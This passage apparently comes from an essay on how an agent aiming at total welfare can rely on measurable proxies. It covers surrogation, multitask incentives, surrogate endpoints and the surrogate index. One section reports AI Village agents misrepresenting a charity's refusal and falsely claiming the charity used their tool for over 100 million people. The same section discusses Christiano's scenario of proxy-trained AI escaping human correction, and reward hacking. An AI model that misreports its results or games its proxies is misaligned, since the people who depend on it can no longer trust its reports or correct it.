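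The foundation can calculate what better knowledge would be worth. If its three scenarios are equally likely, its best choice now is to fund the ministry reform, which has an expected total of 5.33. If it could first learn which scenario was true, it would buy nets in the first, fund the reform in the second and choose the mixed plan in the third, for totals of 10, 20 and 1. The expected total would then be 10.33, a gain of 5. That gain is an upper limit on what the foundation should sacrifice to find out, since a real study would reveal much less and patients would have to wait for it.

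The argument depends on later decision makers being wiser and caring about total welfare. Both are much harder to assess than money saved or studies completed, which are easy to count. A large reserve does harm if the people who inherit it use it badly.

DiGiovanni objects that building capacity has unforeseeable effects too. Recruiting people to a cause or seeking influence over AI policy involves many of the same complications as trying to shape lock-in. For example, a movement that warns about a dangerous technology may draw attention to it and attract people who want to build it. He also finds possible harms in saving money and reflecting quietly, which seem safer. Other donors might copy the foundation and not fund a project that needed money immediately. Thinking about one problem also affects which projects come to mind later, and these could be worse than the ones the agent would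 otherwise have chosen.

He grants that these strategies might help later decision makers, but denies that anyone can show the benefits outweigh the harms. His case against movement building is fairly strong, because a movement can do a great deal of harm if it goes wrong. The harms he suggests for quiet saving are much more speculative, and an agent with precise credences could give them little weight. They matter only to someone who already accepts that an agent must be able to weigh such remote effects before preferring one option to another.

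### Human power as a goal for AI systems

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose giving AI systems the goal of increasing people's power. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and regard it as essential for well-being. An AI system with this goal doesn't need to find out what people want, which changes and is hard to infer.

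For each person, the system considers many events that the person might want to bring about. It uses a model of the world to estimate the probability *V(g)* that the person would achieve goal *g* if they tried, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. The person's power, measured in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ *V(g)*^ζ,

where ζ is a number greater than 1, such as 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two outcomes, is worth zero.

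The system then adds up −2^(−W) over everyone, so that extra power counts for less the more a person already has. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the system takes one person's last bit and gives the other 20 bits, the sum falls slightly below −1. In this example, no gain to the second person can make up for taking away the first person's last choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham also have the system favour higher-scoring actions without always picking the top one, to limit the damage if the measure is faulty. They cautiously suggest that this might be safer than having an AI system maximise utility directly.

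A computer can calculate or approximate this measure from a model of the world and a list of possible goals, which makes it more precise than most ideas about building capacity. But the result depends on the list, and every goal on it counts equally, so options that nobody wants can raise a person's score as much as options they care about deeply. The measure also differs from total welfare by design, because it leaves out animals, gives priority to people with little power, and discounts power that people will have later. An agent that wanted the most total welfare over all time would have to reject at least some of these features, although they may be good reasons for other people to prefer an AI system that uses this measure.

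### What the foundation would fund

The foundation could accept total welfare as its goal and still be advised to make any of the following grants.

| Intermediate goal | A grant it might support | What the foundation could count within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | A programme against child malnutrition | School attendance, earnings, GDP |
| Survival | Early detection of new epidemics | Outbreaks found, laboratories equipped |
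| Better lock-in | Work on treaties about AI or space | Treaties signed |
| Healthy years | Bed nets | Deaths averted, QALYs |
| Later capacity | Research and a financial reserve | Studies completed, money saved |

The bed-net grant is the only one for which the foundation could measure most of the intermediate goal itself. The counts for survival and lock-in measure activity, and an agent could equip many laboratories or secure several treaties without changing *p* or *v*. The goals said to matter most for the far future are often the hardest to measure, because the case for them depends on events that nobody has yet observed. Growth is a partial exception because GDP is reported every quarter, but the figures can't show whether the gains will last.

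## Whether decision makers turn to what is measured

A foundation that aims at total welfare may end up buying bed nets because their effects are easy to count. Critics often say that organisations drift towards whatever they can measure. This behaviour can have different causes. Staff may give numbers too much weight when they compare options. They may judge the options correctly but be rewarded according to the numbers, or they may have concluded that benefits with strong evidence should come first.

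If staff choose the nets because they overweight numbers, describing the nets and the ministry reform in the same format should change their choice. If they choose the nets because pay and donations depend on counts, removing that link should change it. If their preference is reasoned, only better evidence about the reform should change it. Only a reasoned preference gives the foundation grounds for thinking the nets are the better option.

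### Giving numbers too much weight

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias of judgement in 21 experiments, reported in *Does counting change what counts?*, and recorded their plans for each one before collecting data. The eight experiments in the main paper had 9,303 participants, and the 13 in the supplement had 13,936. Participants usually chose between two options, each better in one respect. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a bar graph.

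In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying. The second had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. When a phrase such as "almost certain" replaced a number, participants also saw which percentage it stood for, so everyone had the same information.

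| How participants saw the two attributes | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement as a number, staying in words | 44.2% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Advancement in words, staying as a number | 21.8% |

Switching which attribute appeared as a number changed the result by about 22 percentage points. Results did not differ significantly between the two conditions that used a single format, so the distortion, which Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation, came from putting a number beside a verbal description.

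The effect persisted when choices had real consequences. In one experiment, participants hired another online worker and earned money according to that worker's score in a trivia quiz. They could see each candidate's results in a maths game and a game about angles. The maths result was the better predictor, and participants who saw only the angles result as a number earned 6% less than those who saw only the maths result as a number. So the bias loses people money when the worse predictor is the one given as a number, though it could even help when the better predictor is.

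In another experiment, a representative sample of 602 American adults chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. One charity had a higher rating for accountability and finance, and the other for culture and community. Participants chose the first charity 56.0% of the time when the finance ratings appeared as numbers, but 25.9% of the time when the culture ratings did.

Chang and colleagues' main explanation is that numbers are easier to compare. They tested this by asking people to choose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefits to the community and one with greater efficiency. When the scores were simple fractions such as 75/100, showing the benefit scores as numbers raised support for the more beneficial plan from 75.0% to 84.1%. When the same scores were awkward fractions such as 51/68, showing them as numbers lowered support from 78.4% to 72.7%.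 People who felt comfortable with numbers also showed a stronger bias, but mathematical skill made no detectable difference. In a separate experiment, people rated attributes as equally important with or without numbers, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important.

This is good evidence that people give too much weight to numbers, but it covers only part of the foundation's problem. Participants always had information about both attributes, whereas the foundation has none about much of the remainder, *r*. Describing deaths averted and the quality of the ministry in the same format should reduce the bias between those two effects, but the foundation can't do this for effects that nobody has thought of. The experiments also concerned single choices, so they don't show how an organisation's priorities change over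 the years.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Suppose the foundation wants healthier patients and tracks the number of nets it delivers. Its staff may come to act as though delivering nets were their purpose. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation. It goes further than quantification fixation because staff no longer distinguish the measure from what it stands for.

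Choi and colleagues expected surrogation because people often replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a manager asks whether a strategy's score has gone up instead of whether the strategy is working. In two experiments, managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. With a second measure of the same aim, people may remember that neither one is the aim itself.

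Pay makes surrogation worse but isn't necessary for it. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough, and that distinguishing the measure from the aim takes more effort than confusing them. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it doesn't show that the difference causes bad decisions.

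Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that people who help to choose a strategy are less likely to confuse it with its measures. An agent that has adopted total welfare as its own goal may therefore have some protection against this confusion. But total welfare is far more abstract than most business strategies, so it is harder to think about directly.

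### Rewards for only part of the work

An agent who knows that a measure is incomplete may still pursue it for a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker divides her effort between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured task, *t*₂. Her employer observes *x*, which equals *t*₁ plus a random error, and pays her

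wage = α*x* + β,

where α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed amount. In the simplest version, both tasks are equally tiring, and she is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

An extra hour earns her α on average if she spends it on the measured task and nothing if she spends it on the unmeasured one. She will therefore spend all her time on the measured task if α is positive, however small. If α is zero, she doesn't mind how she divides her time and will follow her employer's instructions.

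Suppose the foundation employs a nurse to hand out nets and treat patients, and it can count the nets but can't observe the treatment. The value of her day is the hours she spends on nets multiplied by the hours she spends with patients. For a fixed wage she will work eight hours and split them equally, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. A bonus for each net might persuade her to work ten hours, but she would spend them all on nets, and the value would be 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract has no bonus.

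If the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worthwhile. When the employer can measure the first task exactly, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost to the worker of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further work on it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate of pay for the measured task is 5. If the tasks don't compete, the ratio is zero and the rate is 10. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the rate is 15. Measurement errors lower the best rate when the worker dislikes risk.

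The model helps explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners typically kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants usually received no explicit bonus. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a franchise owner has a stake in it. In the model, an employer who can separate the tasks does best to give the easily measured ones to one worker with a large bonus and the others to a colleague with a small one.

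These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show how much harm badly designed rewards do. Organizations and Markets' *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (2013) quotes four economists who ran an experiment in Chinese factories. More than twenty years after Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, they wrote that the theory was "decades ahead of the empirical evidence" and that the costs of standard incentive schemes were largely unknown.

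The model also assumes a paid agent whose interests differ from the employer's. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the agent and employer share the same objective, the best result requires no bonus. In this model, an agent that sincerely wants to maximise total welfare therefore has no reason to neglect the part of welfare that isn't measured.

The foundation may still face such rewards from its donors. If they give more whenever it reports more deaths averted, they are in effect paying it a bonus for the measured task. Staff who care only about total welfare might then choose nets to keep the foundation funded, even if they thought the reform would do more good. Donors could weaken this pressure by committing money for several years, regardless of how many deaths the foundation reports averting.

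### The dispute over measurable charity

Critics have long accused effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good, of favouring causes with measurable results. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, are sympathetic to the movement but fault how it compares charities that fight global poverty. When they wrote, GiveWell recommended only nine charities, all supported by several randomised trials. Evaluators then used the good that earlier dollars had done to estimate how much good the next dollar would do.

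That method works for bed nets, because delivering 1,001 nets does only slightly more good than delivering 1,000. It fails when benefits are "lumpy", arriving all at once when a project reaches some threshold. Côté and Steuwer's main example is female genital mutilation. In some communities, a family that refuses the practice harms its daughter's chances of marriage, so each family has a reason to conform while the others do. But if enough families refuse together, the pressure disappears and the practice can collapse, as footbinding in China did within a generation after lasting a thousand years.

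A campaign against such a practice may therefore look useless until just before it succeeds. Suppose a region has 100 villages, and the practice will end everywhere once enough of them reject it, but nobody knows how many are enough. Ending it would be worth 1,000 units of welfare. If 60 villages have rejected it and the threshold has not been reached, the measured benefit is still zero. An evaluator who assumed that future returns would match past ones would stop funding the campaign.

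Côté and Steuwer consider dividing the credit by each participant's Shapley value, the average of what that participant would add across every order in which they could all join. If two farmers together can move a rock that neither can move alone, each gets half the credit. Calculating these shares requires knowing how many participants the task needs. An engineer may know how much money a water treatment plant needs before it can open, but nobody knows in advance how many villages must reject a social norm before it changes.

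An agent with precise credences could still make an estimate. If it initially thought every threshold from 1 to 100 equally likely, the first village would be worth 1,000/100 = 10 units in expectation. After 60 villages without a success, only 40 possible thresholds would remain, and the next village would be worth 1,000/40 = 25 units. The campaign would look better the longer it went without a measured success, at least until the agent began to doubt that any threshold existed. Côté and Steuwer think an agent that knows only the range knows too little to make an estimate. Their objection is decisive against projecting past returns, but whether it also counts against expected value in general depends on the disputed question of whether to use precise probabilities at all.

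Defenders of measurement answer that intuition is a poor guide to which charities work. Côté and Steuwer themselves cite research suggesting that up to 75% of tested social programmes had no measurable benefit. Measurement also lets donors notice failure even when a charity's leaders are persuasive. This is especially important when the beneficiaries, such as farm animals, cannot complain about a bad programme or vote its managers out.

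But failing a trial is only weak evidence that a programme is ineffective if the trial would probably have missed a real effect. Suppose half of all aid programmes and half of all campaigns against harmful norms are effective. A trial detects 90% of the effective aid programmes but only 5% of the effective campaigns, and never gives a false positive. An aid programme that fails the trial then has about a 9% chance of being effective, while a campaign that fails still has about a 49% chance. The foundation should lose confidence in the aid programme but has learned almost nothing about the campaign.

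A donor might accept all this and still prefer the charities with better evidence. GiveWell has said that it generally prefers strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more good. Côté and Steuwer interpret this as aversion to ambiguity, the preference for known odds that many people show in Ellsberg's urn problem. They regard this attitude as permissible but not required, so a donor who doesn't share it makes no mistake by supporting a campaign against a harmful norm. They add that if many donors repeatedly choose the safer option, health and income will always be funded ahead of causes such as liberty.

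Aversion to ambiguity is an awkward defence of favouring well-measured charities if the agent's aim is to maximise total welfare. As Côté and Steuwer explain, it can make the agent choose between the largest total and the option that gives every individual a better prospect by the agent's own cautious standard. A better defence is that shrinking noisy estimates can favour well-measured charities without any special dislike of uncertainty. GiveWell's preference for such charities is therefore compatible with careful maximising, provided GiveWell doesn't treat weak evidence of a benefit as evidence that the benefit is small.

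The movement's spending is also evidence against the charge that it funds only what it can measure. Open Philanthropy, one of its largest funders, has long supported work on pandemics and on risks from advanced AI, where no trial could show that a grant had prevented a catastrophe. This doesn't answer Côté and Steuwer, who limit their criticism to work on poverty, but it shows that people who value evidence can choose causes based on arguments about scale. They may still judge individual projects within those causes by what they can count, such as papers published or people trained.

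### Christiano's prediction about AI systems

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) predicted that machine learning would push people further towards measurable goals. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, and machine learning makes this kind of trial and error far more powerful. Trial and error is less suited to helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help succeeded.

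Christiano gives several similar pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life. He expects people to train AI systems on the measurable goal in each pair and to give those systems growing influence. For a while, he thinks, people will correct the proxies when they go wrong. Eventually the systems may become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and the proxies would then diverge from what people wanted.

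He argues that training improves performance most where feedback is fast and clear. The gap between performance on measurable and unmeasurable goals therefore widens, even if AI systems aren't biased towards numbers and everyone involved knows the two kinds of goal differ. This adds a difference in ability to the multitask model, in which the worker is equally able to do both tasks. Once systems find easy ways to raise the score without serving its purpose, reward hacking also becomes a problem.

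Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked why people would not stop using the systems. He suggested that companies and governments might fall behind their rivals if they did, that those who profit would resist regulation, and that rising scores would make it hard to tell whether anything was wrong. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, questioned one of Clarke's examples, biased algorithms for predicting crime. He said that people might, on reflection, prefer an algorithm that lowers both crime and costs to human officers, who have biases of their own. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to repair problems of this kind. Christiano himself thought that avoiding the catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

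No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the prediction directly. A direct test would give AI agents a broad goal, offer them measurable and unmeasurable ways of advancing it, and vary which ones came with a score. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey, suggests one reason for the gap. Most evaluations measure whether an agent completes a predefined task, so they start with a goal that someone has already made measurable.

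The nearest thing to a test comes from the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share a group chat and each control a computer. In October 2025 its organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), which was written by an AI model and may contain errors, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. They emailed more than 50 organisations about the tool, but nobody used it, and they spent their last day trying to add two missing spaces to a file.

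Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, she concludes that agents with open-ended goals and no scoreboard make up their own signs of success, and often choose bad ones. When the charity Heifer International politely turned down the benefits tool, the agents cited its reply as proof that the tool was useful. They later told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

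This looks like a turn towards proxies, but the agents had less than two weeks and had run into blocked websites, so sending emails and repairing files may have been all they could do. An earlier group of agents had the goal of raising as much money for charity as possible, which has an obvious measure. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes how they compared charities, chose Helen Keller International and set up a donation page. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised about $2,000 in 30 days. The two projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what effect a measurable goal has.

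A later fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders, also complicates the comparison. The agents could count donations, yet Kozobarich found they put more effort into proving their campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors. They had rules against contacting strangers, which made outreach harder. They seem to have turned to what was easy to do, even though they had a good measure of success.

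In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that had to set its own tasks struggled to choose worthwhile ones. It kept generating the same tasks and was sensitive to the wording of its instructions. The experiment did not vary how measurable the goals were, so the repetition may have had nothing to do with measurement.

Developers may respond to aimless activity by tying agents more closely to numbers. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a rule for long-running agents. Each work cycle starts with a check of how long real-world results have been flat, and if they have been flat too long, the rule rejects cycles that produce only more analysis. This is sensible for an agent trying to attract users to a product, because the number of new users is close to the goal. If the foundation applied this rule to deaths averted, the rule could block years of useful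 work on the ministry before any benefit appeared in the count.

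## How well a proxy predicts the outcome it stands for

A foundation that pursues a proxy needs evidence that improving the proxy also improves the outcome it stands for. The best evidence comes from fields where researchers eventually observed the outcome itself and could compare it with earlier measurements. Cancer researchers may judge a drug by whether tumours shrink, because it takes years to find out how long patients live. Economists may judge a school reform by test scores, because the pupils' careers are years away. Statisticians call such an early measurement a surrogate.

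### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate can correlate strongly with an outcome and still poorly predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. Suppose people live longer in districts where they visit clinics more often, but only because those districts are richer. If the foundation paid people in poor districts to visit clinics, visits would rise but nobody would live longer.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This essentially requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the true outcome, then

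P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

This condition means that once we know someone's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received does not help us predict their outcome. For example, blood pressure meets the condition as a surrogate for strokes if two patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke, whether or not they take the drug. Blood pressure does not meet it if the drug also makes blood clot more easily.

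*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a surrogate can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. For example, the share of children sleeping under nets might be a good surrogate for child deaths when shopkeepers hand out the nets, but it would be a worse one when nurses leave their patients to hand them out, because it would not reflect any child deaths caused by the nurses' absence.

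Few surrogates are likely to meet the criteria. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people who design trials, calls them "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Researchers therefore often look for a pattern across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate should also have larger effects on survival, because predicting which patients will survive isn't enough. Checking this requires a collection of finished trials.

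### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a treatment raises a surrogate by 2 units, and each unit adds 3 units to the true outcome. The treatment also lowers the outcome by 8 units through a separate path. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2 × 3 = 6, but the true effect is 6 − 8 = −2. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate results have better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

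In the terms used for total welfare, the measured effect *m* is 6 and the remainder *r* is −8. A trial would look like a success if it recorded only the surrogate. Recording the true outcome too would reveal the problem, because treated people would do 8 units worse than untreated people with the same surrogate result.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes two other causes of the paradox, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified. One is confounding, where something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, healthy people might have more of both, so that each extra unit of the surrogate is associated with 3 more units of the outcome, even though artificially raising the surrogate by 1 unit lowers the outcome by 1. A treatment that raises the surrogate by 2 units would then lower the outcome by 2.

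The paradox can also arise because the same change in the surrogate affects people differently. Suppose half of them gain 3 units of the outcome from each unit of the surrogate and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. A treatment raises the surrogate by 4 units, but only in the people who lose from it. The surrogate rises by 2 on average, so the predicted average gain is 2, but the average outcome falls by 2.

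### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly but, as a trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains, they did not know whether suppressing the extra beats reduced that risk.

The researchers enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. They stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the deaths among the 1,498 patients assigned to these two drugs or their placebos, over an average of ten months.

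| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The researchers had chosen patients in whom the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate, so a failure to suppress them cannot explain the excess deaths. The drugs even increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were supposed to prevent, and the researchers could not explain how.

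*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that previous records of the two drugs, covering more than 3,000 patients, showed no sign of this danger. Some deaths are expected after heart attacks, so without a placebo group it may be hard to notice that a drug is causing more of them.

One notorious case does not show how common the paradox is, but statisticians have recently tried to estimate the risk for particular surrogates. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) starts with a study that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, then estimates how likely a paradox would be in a new study if the relationship between the two changed by various amounts. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) does this with several completed studies. Both methods produce a probability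 of being misled, which is more useful than a verdict that a surrogate is valid or invalid, but both require at least one study that measured the true outcome.

### Combining several early results

A single surrogate often misses part of a treatment's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an experiment that measures how the treatment changes the early results, and a separate set of records that links such results to the late outcome.

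Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, the chance of graduating is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The surrogate index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

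The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and untreated people in the experiment are alike apart from the treatment, once the analyst adjusts for known differences. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early results, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion. If smaller classes also help pupils by improving their social skills, test scores alone will miss that benefit.
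- **Comparability:** people with the same early results and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the experiment and in the older records. A post on a World Bank blog doubts that this would hold if an analyst used Mexican records to interpret a job-training experiment in Guatemala.

Adding early results makes surrogacy more plausible. For example, a misleading advertisement may attract many clicks without selling anything, but an analyst who also measures how long visitors stay on the website is less likely to be fooled. However, Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets alone cannot show whether the three assumptions are true, so someone has to observe the late outcome in an experiment to check them.

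### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a 1980s California programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside to see whether they could have predicted this figure. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over nine years. The table compares the index with a simple extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

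| Quarters of data | Simple extrapolation (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Using six quarters of data, the index was wrong by 0.3 points, while simple extrapolation overestimated the effect by 5.3 points because the programme's early benefits faded. But nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year results. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have predicted about a sixth of the true effect.

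The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and first six quarters. The index may have remained accurate despite this because a difference that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's result from the other's. It would not cancel out if it mainly affected people who had found work through the programme.

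Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, for later researchers to reuse. Newer tests suggest that the library would need many entries. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the California data and confirmed that simple extrapolation misses the long-term effect, and that using more early measurements and more periods helps. But *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) found that the standard index substantially underestimated the four-year effects of Job Corps, another American training programme. The likely cause was an unobserved confounder.

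Statistical checks can also miss a deliberately bad surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) used data from a 1970s training experiment with 445 participants, in which the benchmark effect on 1978 earnings was $1,794. The paper used 1975 earnings as the surrogate. Anyone who knew the dates could have rejected this choice, because the training had not yet begun and could not have changed those earnings. In one version of the test, the resulting estimate was 92% too low. A statistical check for bad surrogates flagged the surrogate in only 12% to 37% of trials, depending on how many participants' later earnings the check could use.

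### Tests on online platforms

Online companies can test surrogates far more often than governments or charities can. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix that compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. It tested whether an index based on 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as direct measurement over 63 days.

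The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no statistically significant effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The index identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Of the changes it recommended, 79% were also significant improvements at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful.

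For a company that runs thousands of experiments, getting answers in two weeks may be worth missing a third of the good ideas. But the test was fairly easy, because the index used early values of the same measure it was predicting, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers, for instance, had reported that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

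Early effects sometimes reverse, especially when a change affects the quality of what users see. Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. A company that relied on the early results would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

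The record of reversals is also incomplete because companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so few long experiments show what happens after a bad start. The participants generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on, and that an index built from notification experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking. They thought it was still necessary to run some long experiments.

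Choosing the right combination of early results can still matter a great deal. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers should receive an offer, with the goal of maximising revenue over 18 months. From the second month, the effect estimated with an index of early results was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue. Choosing customers by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

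### Tests in development economics

The foundation's own projects are more like the trials in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023), which tested the surrogate index on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and follow-up lasted between 5 and 20 years. For each trial, the researchers hid the late outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys and compared the predictions with what had happened.

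The index tended to underestimate the benefits. The average true effect was about 0.105 standard deviations, and the estimates were little more than half that. One probable reason is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Another is that statistical predictions tend to stay close to the average, so they understate how far a successful programme moves people away from it.

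Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound. This is sensible for the average but risky for a single project, because the errors varied widely. If they followed a normal distribution, more than a quarter of the estimates would be too high.

The most useful finding for choosing a proxy is that the index was no more accurate when the early results predicted people's later outcomes well. A child's family background may predict adult income very well, but a school programme doesn't change that background. The early results have to include what the programme changes.

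Uneven errors can also put projects in the wrong order. Suppose the true long-run benefit is 10 units for nets and 14 for the ministry reform. If the index captures 80% of the benefit of nets but only 50% of the benefit of the reform, it gives 8 for nets and 7 for the reform. Bernard and colleagues found larger errors for complicated programmes (0.107 standard deviations on average) than for simple ones (0.059), but they compared only 16 treatments and the difference could be due to chance.

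### Why total welfare cannot be validated

In all these tests, someone observed the outcome that the proxy was supposed to predict. Nobody will ever observe the total welfare that an action produces, so the foundation has no records to show how that total relates to deaths averted, or to broader measures such as GDP or healthy years.

In their work on the surrogate index, Athey and colleagues prove that if an outcome has no upper or lower limit and the treatment may affect it by paths that bypass the surrogates, the data cannot rule out an effect of any size. Total welfare has no such limits. Even for employment rates, which must lie between 0 and 100%, dropping the surrogacy assumption, which excludes such paths, widened their six-quarter estimate to a range from −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

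If the treatment's effect through all other paths is at most *c* in either direction, and the other two assumptions hold, the true effect lies within *c* of the prediction. No surrogate study provides such a bound for total welfare, and Greaves's doubts about population growth are a reason to expect the other effects to be large.

### What follow-up over decades could show

Researchers could learn much more by following more trials over the long run. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* found that they had done this for relatively few trials, but could realistically follow a meaningful subset of the others. Chen and Ritzwoller cite a review of early-childhood education programmes that found only one randomised evaluation reporting long-term effects on employment.

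With more such studies, the foundation could check whether the projects that look best after five years still look best after twenty, and measure how quickly benefits fade. It could also move some effects from *r* to *m*, such as how many children parents have after a net campaign and whether clinics recover the nurses they lost.

A few studies would leave considerable doubt. If the foundation found 20 comparable programmes and none had changed from beneficial to harmful within twenty years, the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

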